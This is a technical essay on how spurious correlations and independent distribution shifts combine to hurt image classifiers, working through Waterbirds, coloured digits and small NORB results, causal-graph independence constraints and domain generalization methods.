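A combined test could be harder than either single test merely because it contains two sources of error. The more interesting possibility is that each shift makes the other worse, so that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Let $B$ be the accuracy without either shift, $a_s$ the accuracy with the spurious correlation alone, $a_i$ the accuracy with the independent shift alone and $a_c$ the accuracy with both. The interaction is the combined loss minus the two separate losses:

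$$I = (B - a_c) - (B - a_s) - (B - a_i) = a_s + a_i - a_c - B.$$

A positive value means that the combination costs more than the two shifts do separately.

For the digits, 75% can stand in for $B$, since it is the best accuracy attainable without colour. ERM gets 30.9% with the colour shift, a loss of 44.1 points, and 61.9% with the rotation shift, a loss of 13.1 points. If the losses simply added, ERM would lose 57.2 points under both shifts and get 17.8%. Its measured accuracy is 25.2%, which is lower than with either shift alone but 7.4 points higher than adding the losses predicts, so the interaction is −7.4 points.

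The choice of 75% for $B$ matters little. A real network won't quite reach 75%, and a lower $B$ makes both separate losses smaller. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network trained on the same task with the colour removed scored 73.0% on the test set. With that value, the predicted accuracy becomes 19.8%, still below 25.2%. The interaction would turn positive only if $B$ were below 67.6%.

The scale on which the losses are added matters more, because a loss of 13 points means something different to a classifier at 75% than to one at 31%. There are other reasonable ways to combine the two single-shift results:

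| Way of combining the two results | Predicted accuracy with both shifts |
|---|---|
| Add the losses in percentage points | 17.8% |
| Add the losses in log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones | 19.5% |
| Multiply the fractions of the 75% that survive each shift | 25.5% |
| Keep following colour on 68% of images, and let rotation affect only the rest | 26.7% |
| Measured by Kaur and colleagues | 25.2% |

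The last of the four predictions, based on the simple model above, gives a reason why the combined loss shouldn't equal the sum of the separate losses. Rotation makes digits harder to recognize, which hurts only when the classifier uses shape. A classifier that classifies every image by shape loses 13.1 points to rotation. One that does so for a third of the images should lose about 4.2 points, and ERM lost 5.7. The 1.5-point difference is too small to support a conclusion.

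A second possible reason is that an unfamiliar kind of image weakens the shortcut's effect. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes a case study on diagnosing skin cancer, found that patterns unseen in training can reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. The researchers had instead expected biased models to rely more on the shortcut when the core features were missing. ERM's score on the digits doesn't require this explanation, since it is slightly lower than the model with a constant share predicts.

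On small NORB the numbers leave even less room for a positive interaction. ERM scores 65.5% with the lighting shift alone and 64.0% with both. Putting these into the formula gives

$$I = a_i + 1.5 - B,$$

which is positive only if a change of azimuth on its own costs less than 1.5 points. That's unlikely, given that the test shows toys from directions the network has never seen. The 1.5 points could themselves be chance, as they rest on three seeds. Once the lighting has misled the network, the new viewing direction seems to add almost nothing, which fits the finding of Jeon and colleagues that the harder of two shifts tends to dominate.

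### The missing weather-only result

Waterbirds shows by far the largest extra loss for ERM, so it would be the most promising place to look for a positive interaction. But the formula needs four numbers, and Kaur and colleagues provide two of them, the 66.0% for the original dataset and the 37.0% for the combined one. Since no version of Waterbirds changes only the weather, $a_i$ is unknown. So is $B$, the worst-group accuracy when neither the link with the background nor the weather changes. Inserting what is known gives

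$$I = 29.0 - (B - a_i).$$

The sign of the interaction depends on how much accuracy a classifier with no background shortcut would lose to the change of weather. If its worst-group accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the interaction would be 19 points, meaning that the two shifts together lower accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects. If it fell from 90% to 55%, the interaction would be −6 points, similar to the result on the digits. Both are plausible, since the simulated rain blurs the whole picture and nobody has reported how well a network recognises these birds through it.

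ERM's accuracy on birds in front of their usual scenery can't substitute for a weather-only result. A network that follows the background will still classify most of those birds correctly when rain hides them, so a small loss there would be weak evidence of how visible the birds are. The weather-only run requires its own training set, with the same darkened images but each kind of bird split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

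## Why can a training rule that suits one shift fail on two?

Many methods for shifted data add an independence constraint to ordinary training, which requires the network's internal representation of an image to carry no information about the domain or some attribute. Kaur and colleagues argue that the right constraint depends on how the attribute became associated with the label. A method with one built-in constraint may therefore help the classifier handle one attribute but make it handle another worse, and a combined shift puts both attributes into the same images. The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but it explains less of the Waterbirds results than one might expect.

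### Reading independence off a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. D-separation is a procedure for working out from the graph which variables must be independent. It traces every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether each path is open or closed. The two variables are independent if every path is closed, and usually correlated if any path is open.

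Whether a path is open depends on the variables along it, and on which of them the analyst holds fixed, that is, looks only at cases with the same value:

| Middle of the path | Nothing held fixed | Middle variable held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | Open | Closed |
| Common cause, A ← B → C | Open | Closed |
| Common effect, A → B ← C | Closed | Open |

The common effect is the least intuitive case. Holding an effect fixed can create a correlation between its causes. For example, rain and a garden sprinkler can both wet a lawn, and the two may be unrelated. But among the days when the lawn is wet, those without rain are very likely days when the sprinkler was on.

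### Four kinds of attribute

Kaur and colleagues draw one general graph, which they call canonical. The core features $X_c$ influence the label $Y$ and combine with the attributes $A$ to produce the image $X$, the network's only input. The domain $E$ influences the attributes. The graph does not specify why an attribute and the label might be correlated, and there are four ways to complete it.

An independent attribute, such as the weather in the weather Waterbirds dataset, has no link with the label. A causal attribute, such as the background in the same dataset, is one the label influences.

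A confounded attribute shares a hidden cause with the label. Suppose one hospital's doctors diagnose an illness more readily than another's, and its scanner produces brighter images. Brightness then predicts the diagnosis, although neither influences the other.

A selected attribute is correlated with the label because of how the data were collected. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), a dataset includes only films with many reviews. Most romantic comedies have that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do, so genre predicts the score within the dataset. Genre and score both affect whether a film is included, and anyone who uses the dataset is conditioning on inclusion.

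Here $\phi$ is the network's representation, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". A representation that captured only the core features would satisfy every independence that holds for $X_c$. So a constraint is valid for a kind of attribute if the graph implies that it holds for $X_c$. In the table, $C$ is the hidden common cause and $S$ is inclusion in the dataset.

| Kind of attribute | Path from core features to attribute | Independent overall, $\phi \perp A$ | Independent within each class, $\phi \perp A \mid Y$ |
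|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None through the label | Valid | Valid |
| Causal | $X_c \to Y \to A$ | Invalid | Valid |
| Confounded | $X_c \to Y \leftarrow C \to A$ | Valid | Invalid |
| Selected | $X_c \to Y \to S \leftarrow A$, with $S$ fixed | Invalid | Valid |

Another path, $X_c \to X \leftarrow A$, always runs through the image, but it stays closed because the image is a common effect of $X_c$ and $A$.

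The domain can open another path between the core features and the attributes. In small NORB, different domains contain different toys, so the domain is correlated with the core features, and it also influences the attributes. Holding the domain fixed closes this path, so in such data the constraints marked valid hold only within each domain. The constraint that suits lighting is then $\phi \perp A \mid Y, E$, which means that $\phi$ is independent of $A$ within each class and domain.

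### What the wrong constraint costs

Take a training set in which half of the birds are waterbirds and the background matches the bird in 95% of the images of each class. Suppose that the classifier's answers must be independent of the background overall. It must then answer "waterbird" for the same share $r$ of the images on water as on land. On water 95% of the birds are waterbirds, so at least $|0.95-r|$ of the answers there are wrong. On land only 5% are waterbirds, so at least $|r-0.05|$ are wrong. Half of the images have each background, which gives

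$$\text{accuracy} \le 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.95-r|+|r-0.05|\big) \le 0.55.$$

No choice of $r$ gives an accuracy above 55%. A classifier that labelled every bird correctly would break the constraint, because it would label 95% of the images on water "waterbird" but only 5% of those on land.

Requiring independence within each class does not force the classifier to make mistakes. A perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for every waterbird, whether it stands on land or on water, so among waterbirds the answer is independent of the background. The same holds for landbirds, so training accuracy can reach 100%. A classifier that follows the background breaks this constraint because its answers for waterbirds change with the background.

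The limit on accuracy is similar for Waterbirds, although its classes are unequal. In training batches with equal numbers of land and water images, about 1.6% of the birds on land and 85% of those on water are waterbirds. If predictions must be independent of the background overall, accuracy on these batches can't exceed 58%.

For a confounded attribute, the two constraints swap roles. Suppose half of the patients at each of the two hospitals show signs of the illness. The strict hospital diagnoses only those patients, while the ready one also diagnoses half of the patients without signs. Signs are equally common at both hospitals, so overall they are independent of how bright the scan is. Among diagnosed patients, however, everyone at the strict hospital has signs, compared with two thirds at the ready one. A representation of the signs alone would therefore break the within-class constraint,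 and a network forced to satisfy that constraint would have to distort or discard information about the signs.

Weather creates no conflict because, on average, half of the training images of each bird and background are dark. A perfect bird classifier therefore satisfies both constraints.

### The two theorems

Kaur and colleagues consider all the distributions that fit a given graph and have the same $P(Y \mid X_c)$ but differ in $P(A \mid Y)$. They prove that a predictor whose expected loss is the same on all of them must satisfy every conditional independence that the graph guarantees for $X_c$. Roughly, a predictor that used only the core features would satisfy these independences, so one that breaks any of them must be using the attribute, and changing how the attribute is associated with the label can raise its loss.

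Their impossibility theorem shows that no single independence constraint over $X_c$, $A$ and $Y$ is valid for every way of completing the canonical graph. So for any algorithm that relies on one fixed constraint, there is a graph and a training set that fits it for which the algorithm can't produce a predictor with equal loss across the family.

The table of the four kinds already contains most of the proof. Overall independence fails for causal and selected attributes, and independence within each class fails for confounded ones. A third possible constraint is that the label be independent of the attribute given the representation, $Y \perp A \mid \phi$, but the graph guarantees this only for independent attributes. In the other three kinds, the label and the attribute have a separate link that remains when the core features are held fixed.

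The theorem also covers single shifts, because no constraint suits all datasets even when each has only one attribute. The problem is harder to avoid with two attributes, because if one is causal and the other confounded, each needs a different constraint. Picking the best method for that dataset therefore isn't enough.

The impossibility depends on the assumption that the core features influence the label. If the label instead influences the core features, as when someone is told to write a 7 and then writes it, the confounded path becomes $X_c \leftarrow Y \leftarrow C \to A$, and holding the label fixed now closes it. Kaur and colleagues show in their supplement that independence within each class is then valid for all four kinds of attribute. For many datasets, people could reasonably disagree about whether the features influence the label or the label influences the features.

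*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that a fixed constraint fails on some shifts, and describes this as consistent with the finding that no domain generalization method reliably beats ERM. The connection is loose, because in six of the seven datasets behind that finding, a new domain mostly changes how the images look. Both constraints in the table are valid for an attribute unrelated to the label, so a wrong choice between them can't be the main reason methods did no better than ERM on those datasets.

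### Which constraint each method imposes

Existing methods mostly work with domain labels and don't ask for attribute labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, describe several of them by the quantity that each one tries to equalise across domains, which lines up with the constraints that Kaur and colleagues assign:

| Method | What it makes similar across domains | Constraint |
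|---|---|---|
| MMD | The distribution of the features | $\phi \perp E$ |
| CORAL | The variances and covariances of the features | $\phi \perp E$ |
| DANN | The features, until a second network can't tell the domains apart | $\phi \perp E$ |
| C-MMD | The distribution of the features within each class | $\phi \perp E \mid Y$ |
| CDANN | The features within each class, judged by a second network | $\phi \perp E \mid Y$ |
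| IRM | The best final classifier on top of the features | $Y \perp E \mid \phi$ |
| VREx | The loss | $Y \perp E \mid \phi$ |

The match is approximate in places. Two domains can have equal variances but different distributions, or equal losses for different reasons.

None of these methods enforces its constraint strictly. Each adds a penalty to the average loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. For C-MMD the total is

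$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{e \neq e'} \text{MMD}\big(P(\phi \mid y, e),\, P(\phi \mid y, e')\big),$$

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a measure of the distance between two distributions. Plain MMD drops the class $y$ and compares whole domains.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the theoretical justifications for MMD, CORAL, DANN, IRM and VREx assume that the core features have the same distribution in every domain. Waterbirds badly violates this assumption when Kaur and colleagues split it by background, because one domain is nearly all landbirds and the other is mostly waterbirds. CDANN needs only the weaker assumption that the core features have the same distribution across domains within each class.

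The domains in Waterbirds are the two backgrounds, so a constraint on the domain is a constraint on the background. MMD, CORAL and DANN therefore impose the overall independence that capped accuracy at 58%, while C-MMD and CDANN impose the valid constraint. The graph doesn't guarantee IRM's constraint for a causal attribute, but it happens to hold here because the bird fully determines the label. Once the bird is known, the background gives no further information about the label.

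### Why domain labels miss the colour of the digits

On the coloured digits, each domain combines an angle with a reliability of colour, 90% in one domain and 80% in the other. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that follows colour alone gives each answer half of the time in both domains. Its answers are then independent of the domain, so the constraint behind MMD, CORAL and DANN does not penalise them. This may be why MMD scored about the same as ERM on the colour-only test in Kaur and colleagues' experiment, though not in Ye and colleagues', where it reached 50.7%. Strong penalties can push a network towards ignoring its input, which improves the score on this test.

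C-MMD penalises a slightly larger difference. Among digits of one class, the colour-following classifier is right on 90% in one domain and 80% in the other, a difference of 10 points. If the penalty compared red and green digits within each class, the difference would be 100 points, because the classifier's answer depends only on colour.

A method can therefore suit one shift and fail on two. When only the rotation changes, the domain label is the angle, so a penalty on domain information directly discourages the model from relying on the angle. Once colour also predicts the class label, the same penalty still discourages reliance on the angle but has little effect on reliance on colour. This can happen even when the constraint is valid, as long as the domain labels capture one attribute much better than the other.

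### Tests of the constraints on toy images

Kaur and colleagues tested the choice of constraint most directly on small NORB, with lighting as the only spurious attribute. They trained with four constraints on lighting and measured accuracy on the unseen domain:

| Constraint on lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent overall | 72.7% |
| Independent within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent within each class | 79.7% |
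| Independent within each class and domain | 85.4% |

The graph predicts this order. Holding the class fixed adds 7.0 points if the domain is not held fixed and 9.2 if it is. Holding the domain fixed adds 3.5 points if the class is not held fixed and 5.7 if it is, which is consistent with the domains containing different toys.

But all four versions score above ERM, which got 65.5% on the same shift. Even a constraint that the theory rejects brought a gain of about 7 points. A small penalty can discourage the network from relying on lighting without forcing full independence, and tuning the penalty weight tends to find a value that does this. As the weight grew, accuracy fell sharply under an invalid constraint but held up across a wide range of weights under the valid one. This fits the 55% calculation, because a good classifier has to violate the invalid constraint and a heavier penalty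 makes that harder.

In a further test, both lighting and azimuth change. Accuracy was 69.6% when each attribute had the constraint that suits it. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the two constraints, accuracy fell to 65.1%, about a point above ERM's 64.0%. Azimuth is an independent attribute, so lighting's constraint is valid for it too. The damage presumably came from lighting, whose new constraint ignored the class. A useful extra run would have applied lighting's original constraint, independence within each class and domain, to both attributes to show whether they need different constraints here.

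The right constraints also lost much of their gain when the second shift was added, even though they were valid for both shifts. They gave 85.4% with lighting alone and 69.6% with both shifts, a drop of 15.8 points, compared with 1.5 for ERM.

### Does the theorem explain the Waterbirds results?

I think a single training rule can mostly suit background and weather together. Background is causal and weather is independent, and independence within each class is a valid constraint for both. Independence within each class and domain is also valid for both, wherever a domain contains more than one value of the attribute. The theorem rules out a constraint that works for all four kinds of attribute, but the within-class constraint fails only on the confounded kind, which this pair doesn't include. None of the three image benchmarks includes a confounded attribute either, so they can show that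 overall independence is a poor choice for a causal attribute, but not that any single constraint must fail.

C-MMD is a convenient test because it already imposes the valid constraint on the background. It scored 52.3% on the worst group of weather Waterbirds, above ERM's 37.0% but 18 points below CACM, which also receives labels for the weather.

Those labels may not account for all of the 18 points. The original dataset has no weather to label, so C-MMD and CACM impose the same constraint on the background. CACM still scored 84.5%, while no existing method, including C-MMD, scored above 74.2%. Two methods with the same constraint can therefore differ by at least 10 points because of how they compute the penalty, how they are tuned, or chance.

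Kaur and colleagues' additional experiment is a more direct test because it split the data into four domains by background and weather, giving every existing method that uses domain labels access to the weather labels. C-MMD now required the features to be independent of background and weather together within each class, a constraint that is valid for the pair and covers both attributes. C-MMD's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.9%, while ERM's rose to 43.0%, so C-MMD's lead shrank from 15.3 points to 2.9.

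Changes of 6 points between these runs may be partly noise, as ERM's change suggests, so I wouldn't conclude that the weather labels did harm. But the method clearly still failed, even with a valid constraint and labels for both attributes.

CACM's score in the same experiment can't settle the matter, because the 84.5% printed there is probably a copying error.

The theorem also explains little about methods that impose no independence constraint, such as ERM, MLDG and Mixup. Zhang and colleagues describe MLDG as a way of making the gradients from different domains agree, and Mixup as a way of creating new examples that cover more combinations of features. The necessity result does explain why ERM is vulnerable, since a network that relies on the background violates a necessary condition. But ERM violates that condition on the original dataset too, so its further loss of 29 points when the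 weather changes needs another explanation.

### Other reasons why a valid constraint might fail

The most obvious possible reason is that rain never occurs in training. The penalty can compare bright images with dark ones, and a network might learn to represent both in the same way, but that comparison doesn't involve blur. The same network can still fail to recognize a bird when simulated rain smears its bill. Zhang and colleagues prove that a predictor generalizes optimally if it fits the training distribution as well as possible, if its output never changes with the non-core features, and if every core feature at test time also occurred in training. The second condition covers all values of the non-core features, including unseen ones, while a penalty can act only on the values in the training data.

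The shortage of waterbirds on land probably matters as well. Fewer than a quarter of the land batches contain any waterbird, and only about one in forty contains two or more, so in most steps C-MMD has no waterbirds on land to compare with those on water. With four domains, if the batches still hold 16 images per domain, a bright and a dark waterbird on land appear in the same step only about 5% of the time. This could be why the additional labels did so little for C-MMD.

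Memorisation may weaken the constraint further. Large networks can classify every training image correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' did, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network's answers on the training images are then the same for every bird of a class, so within each class they are independent of background and weather, even if the network relies on the background for new birds. The penalties act on the internal features, which gives them more to constrain than the final answers would. But they too measure independence on training images, and a network with enough capacity may satisfy them there but not on new images.

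More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published scores don't show how much each contributes to the drop in performance. Testing on dark images instead of rainy ones would remove the first possible cause but leave the other two. Adding more waterbirds on land to the training set would mainly address the shortage of those examples.

### Necessary conditions and unobserved attributes

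Even perfect independence on unlimited data wouldn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the background. It wouldn't guarantee a useful classifier either, since one that always answers "waterbird" is useless even though its answers are independent of everything.

A less trivial one uses the background for every bird. Suppose half of the waterbirds are gulls and half are ducks, and both species have the same mix of backgrounds. The classifier answers "waterbird" for gulls only when they are on water, and for ducks only when they are on land. It therefore gives that answer for half of the waterbirds on water (the gulls) and half of those on land (the ducks). The answer is independent of the background within the class, yet moving any of these birds to the other background would change it.

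*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that if changing the spurious feature alone would never change a predictor's output, the predictor satisfies the conditional independence. The reverse doesn't hold, and satisfying the independence places no limit on how much the output can change. Zhang and colleagues likewise regard what the multi-domain methods enforce as necessary but not sufficient. They see stronger evidence in pairs of images with the same core features and different non-core ones, such as one bird pasted onto two backgrounds, because a pair tests directly whether the output changes. Such pairs are easy to make for Waterbirds, whose images are already composites, but much harder to collect for hospital scans.

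A constraint also can't act on an attribute if nobody recorded it and the domains don't track it, because the penalty then has no way to compare images that differ in that attribute. Weather is such an attribute in the two-domain version of Waterbirds, where each domain contains equal numbers of bright and dark images.

Even when an attribute is recorded, someone has to decide which of the four kinds it is. The people who built a synthetic benchmark know, but in a collection of scans, brightness might be correlated with the diagnosis because of the hospital, because sicker patients go to a different scanner, or because of which scans ended up in the archive. The first reason calls for independence overall, and the other two call for independence within each class. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) points out that in practice we often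 can't be sure we know the full causal graph or what has shifted, and can sometimes identify only a few of the arrows.

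## How does bad weather change the cues a classifier relies on?

ERM may lose so much more accuracy on Waterbirds in the rain because the rain hides the bird more than the scenery. A blurred bill is hard to make out, but a lake or a forest fills most of the picture and may still be recognisable from its broad colours and shapes. The trained network is the same in any weather, but in the rain it gets less evidence from the bird, so the background has more influence on the answer.

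### A model with two cues

A small model shows how much damage this could do. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for simplicity. Suppose the classifier adds up its evidence in a score

$$s = 2c + b + \varepsilon$$

and answers "waterbird" if $s$ is positive. The core cue $c$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background cue $b$ is +1 for water and −1 for land, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bird counts twice as much as the background.

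A waterbird on water has an average score of 3, so the classifier errs only when the noise is below −3, and it is right 99.9% of the time. A waterbird on land has an average score of 1, so accuracy is 84.1%. If rain halves the bird's contribution from 2 to 1 and leaves the background's unchanged, the average scores fall to 2 and 0. Accuracy is then 97.7% when the cues agree and 50% when they conflict. The figures for landbirds are the same by symmetry.

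| Test images | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Training mix, 95% matching and 5% conflicting | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Background always conflicts with the bird | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When only the weather changes and the backgrounds keep their training mix, the classifier's accuracy falls 3.7 points to 95.3%. When only the backgrounds change, it falls 14.9 points to 84.1%. If the two losses simply added, accuracy on conflicting backgrounds in the rain would be about 80%, but it is 50%, which is chance level. By the interaction formula used earlier, the two shifts together lower accuracy by about 30 points more than the sum of their separate losses.

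The two effects on the score, however, add exactly. A conflicting background lowers the average score by 2 and rain lowers it by 1, so together they lower it by 3. The extra loss appears only when the score is converted to accuracy, because a small drop in the score changes many more answers when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. The one-unit drop from rain lowers accuracy by 2.1 points when the background matches and by 34.1 points when it conflicts. Conflicting images make up only 5% of the weather-only test, so their loss lowers that test's accuracy by just 1.7 points.

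### Do real networks add up their cues?

There is some evidence that the effects of separate cues on a classifier's scores roughly add together. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined logits, the scores a network computes for each class before it outputs a prediction. On Waterbirds, the logits for a complete image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

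In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on images that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Blurring the image and strengthening the expectation each made the models more likely to give the expected answer. The two effects added in log-odds, with no detectable interaction. This is only an analogy, because the competing cue is prior knowledge rather than a background. The additive formula explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items.

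A classifier may not simply add the evidence from the object and the background when the two are very different. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that were increasingly unrelated to them, and the accuracy of 35 models fell by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related pairs. They then looked inside one model, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. In some errors, many patches still indicated the right object, as if the background had merely outweighed it. But most of the drop came from errors in which few patches indicated the right object. The conflicting background seems to have weakened the evidence for the object, which wouldn't happen if the model simply added the two.

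### Networks learn more about the bird than they use

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might never have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested each network on the usual composite images and on the same birds against plain grey:

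| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Grey backgrounds raised the second network's accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, within two points of the network trained only on grey. The second network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as it could have, but on the composite images the background often influenced its predictions more than the bird did. Even the network trained without any conflicting backgrounds reached 94% on grey.

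These figures give the two-cue model more realistic numbers. If a network gets 93.7% right without a background, the bird's signal is about 1.53 times the standard deviation of the noise. To bring accuracy down to 73.8%, a conflicting background must subtract about 0.89 standard deviations. The bird's signal is then about 1.7 times as strong as the background's, close to the illustration's 2 to 1. If rain halved only the bird's signal, accuracy on conflicting images would drop to about 45%. This calculation is rough because it treats two worst-group scores as if they came from the same birds.

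The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn a link between scenery and label. It still lost 20 points when tested on real scenery. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore cause errors even when a classifier has not learned to use the background as a shortcut, and unfamiliar weather might too.

In a similar test, *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) removed the background cue from Waterbirds images at test time. Averaged over two kinds of network, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. The two-cue model predicts both changes, because the background misleads the classifier on some images and helps it on the others.

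### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The background is less predictive than the bird but may be more available, which would explain why a network gives it so much weight.

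In the first experiments, networks were trained on artificial data with two features. One indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable but was made more available by multiplying its signal. When the multiplier was large enough, the networks relied more on the less reliable feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more.

They also derived how signal strength and predictivity trade off in a simplified two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the strength of the feature's signal and $\mu$ is a number that increases with its predictivity. At 99% predictivity $\mu$ is 2.33, and at 95% it is 1.64. By this rule, a background with 95% predictivity outweighs a bird with 99% predictivity once the background's signal is more than 1.42 times as strong. The derivation rests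 on several approximations, so the exact threshold shouldn't be applied to a ResNet.

Hermann and colleagues then turned to Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting images fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier with the same information. They also made the backgrounds of the training images less available in several ways, with at least 500 training runs for each:

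- enlarging the bird, which leaves less room for scenery
- cutting out parts of the background
- removing its colour
- filtering out its fine detail
- adding noise to it

All of these changes made the networks rely more on the bird. They were made during training, so they show how a network learns to weight its cues, not how it responds when rain first appears at test time. By then the weights are fixed, and the weather can only change how much of each cue reaches the network. Training on darkened images, as in Kaur and colleagues' benchmark, could also have changed the weights, but their results don't show in which direction.

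### Does blur hide the object more than the background?

The explanation at the start of this section assumes that bad weather changes the cues a classifier relies on. The best support comes from *Putting visual object recognition in context*, in which Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) blurred either the object or everything around it. They tested people and a network that combines a close-up of the object with a view of the whole scene. The surroundings helped both people and the network name the object, especially when it was small.

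On images of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, blurring the surroundings with a standard deviation of up to 8 pixels made no measurable difference to people's accuracy, and the benefit of the surroundings disappeared only at 32 pixels. The network showed a similar pattern. Blurring the object by the same amount instead reduced accuracy more for the two larger of the three object sizes tested, even though it changed far fewer pixels.

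The simulated rain in weather Waterbirds is probably mild enough that scenery remains useful. Its 7-by-7 averaging has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, or 0.4% of the width of a 500-pixel image. The 8-pixel blur that left the benefit of scenery intact is 0.6% of the image's longer side. Even if the rain is added after the image is shrunk to 224 pixels, the blur is 0.9% of the width, well below the 2.5% at which the benefit disappeared. But the blur experiments used everyday objects in their normal surroundings, and telling a lake from a forest may require more or less detail.

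*Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (Joshi, Haney and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal features of two networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other scenes. Blurring only the object changed the first network's features a lot and the second's only slightly, as expected when the scenery stays sharp. A more relevant test blurred the whole image. When the classes came from clearly different settings, a classifier that used both sets of features still did better than one that used only the object features, so some information about the scene must have survived the blur.

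Other results suggest that the background cue is easier to weaken than this. Hermann and colleagues' networks relied less on the background when it lacked fine detail in the training images, so the texture of leaves or waves seems to be part of the cue. If so, blur should weaken it too. In object detection, where a model must also locate the objects, *ContextShift* (2026) found that replacing the background with coarse random patterns did more harm than replacing it with a plain colour or a smooth gradient. Coarse structure therefore has an effect as well, though random patterns differ from a real background that has been blurred.

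Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added equally strong random noise either to the object or to the background. With $a_{fg}$ as the accuracy when the noise is on the object, $a_{bg}$ as the accuracy when it is on the background, and $\bar a$ as their average, they compute

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

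Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. If accuracy is 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, RFS is 0.33.

On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, but the reverse was true for many bird images, apparently because the networks had learned to rely on twigs and branches. As the noise grew stronger, relative sensitivity to object and background stayed about the same in ResNets, the kind of network used on weather Waterbirds, while transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object. These results give no sign that degradation generally spares the background, but noise differs from blur because it adds false detail to smooth areas such as sky and water. RFS also combines how much a network relies on a region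 with how easily noise spoils that region.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers that test how well each possible label helps them remove noise from an image. These classifiers, by contrast, appear to rely more on the background at the noisier steps of that process.

### Weather on the background alone

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) applied fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation only to the background and left the object sharp. It compared this with replacing or blacking out the background. The comparison used ImageNet-9, a test set that *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) built by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 that scored 95.9% on the original images lost 2.5 points on average when the background was degraded and 10.0 points when it was replaced or removed.

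A small loss in accuracy doesn't show that the degraded backgrounds remained legible, because a sharp object gives the classifier enough evidence either way. Most of the original photographs presumably have backgrounds that suit the object. In the two-cue model, if the weather halved the background's signal in such images, the average score would fall from 3 to 2.5 and accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

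### The rival explanation

An unfamiliar corruption may weaken every feature by about the same proportion. Rain would then make the network worse at recognising both birds and scenery, but the balance between them would stay the same. In the model, this means halving both signals, which would have the same effect on accuracy as doubling the noise.

| Test images | Clear weather | Rain halves the bird's signal | Rain halves both signals |
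|---|---|---|---|
| Matching background | 99.9% | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Training mix of backgrounds | 99.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| Conflicting background | 84.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Bird on plain grey | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The combined loss also exceeds the sum of the separate losses under the rival explanation, by about 8 points, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that the classifier relies more on the background in bad weather. Testing it on birds in rain against a plain grey background wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict 84.1%.

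ERM's 37.0% on weather Waterbirds seems to favour the first explanation. Weakening both cues equally can lower accuracy on conflicting images towards 50% but not below it, whereas hiding only the bird can lower it further because the background then determines the prediction. However, this simple model treats the two classes symmetrically, and a real network may not. If rain pushes the network's predictions towards "landbird" for every bird, accuracy for waterbirds on land could fall below 50% even though both cues weakened equally. The other groups' accuracies would help distinguish these two cases. A general drift towards "landbird" should also lower accuracy for waterbirds on water and raise it for landbirds on water, whereas loss of the bird's signal should lower it for landbirds on water.

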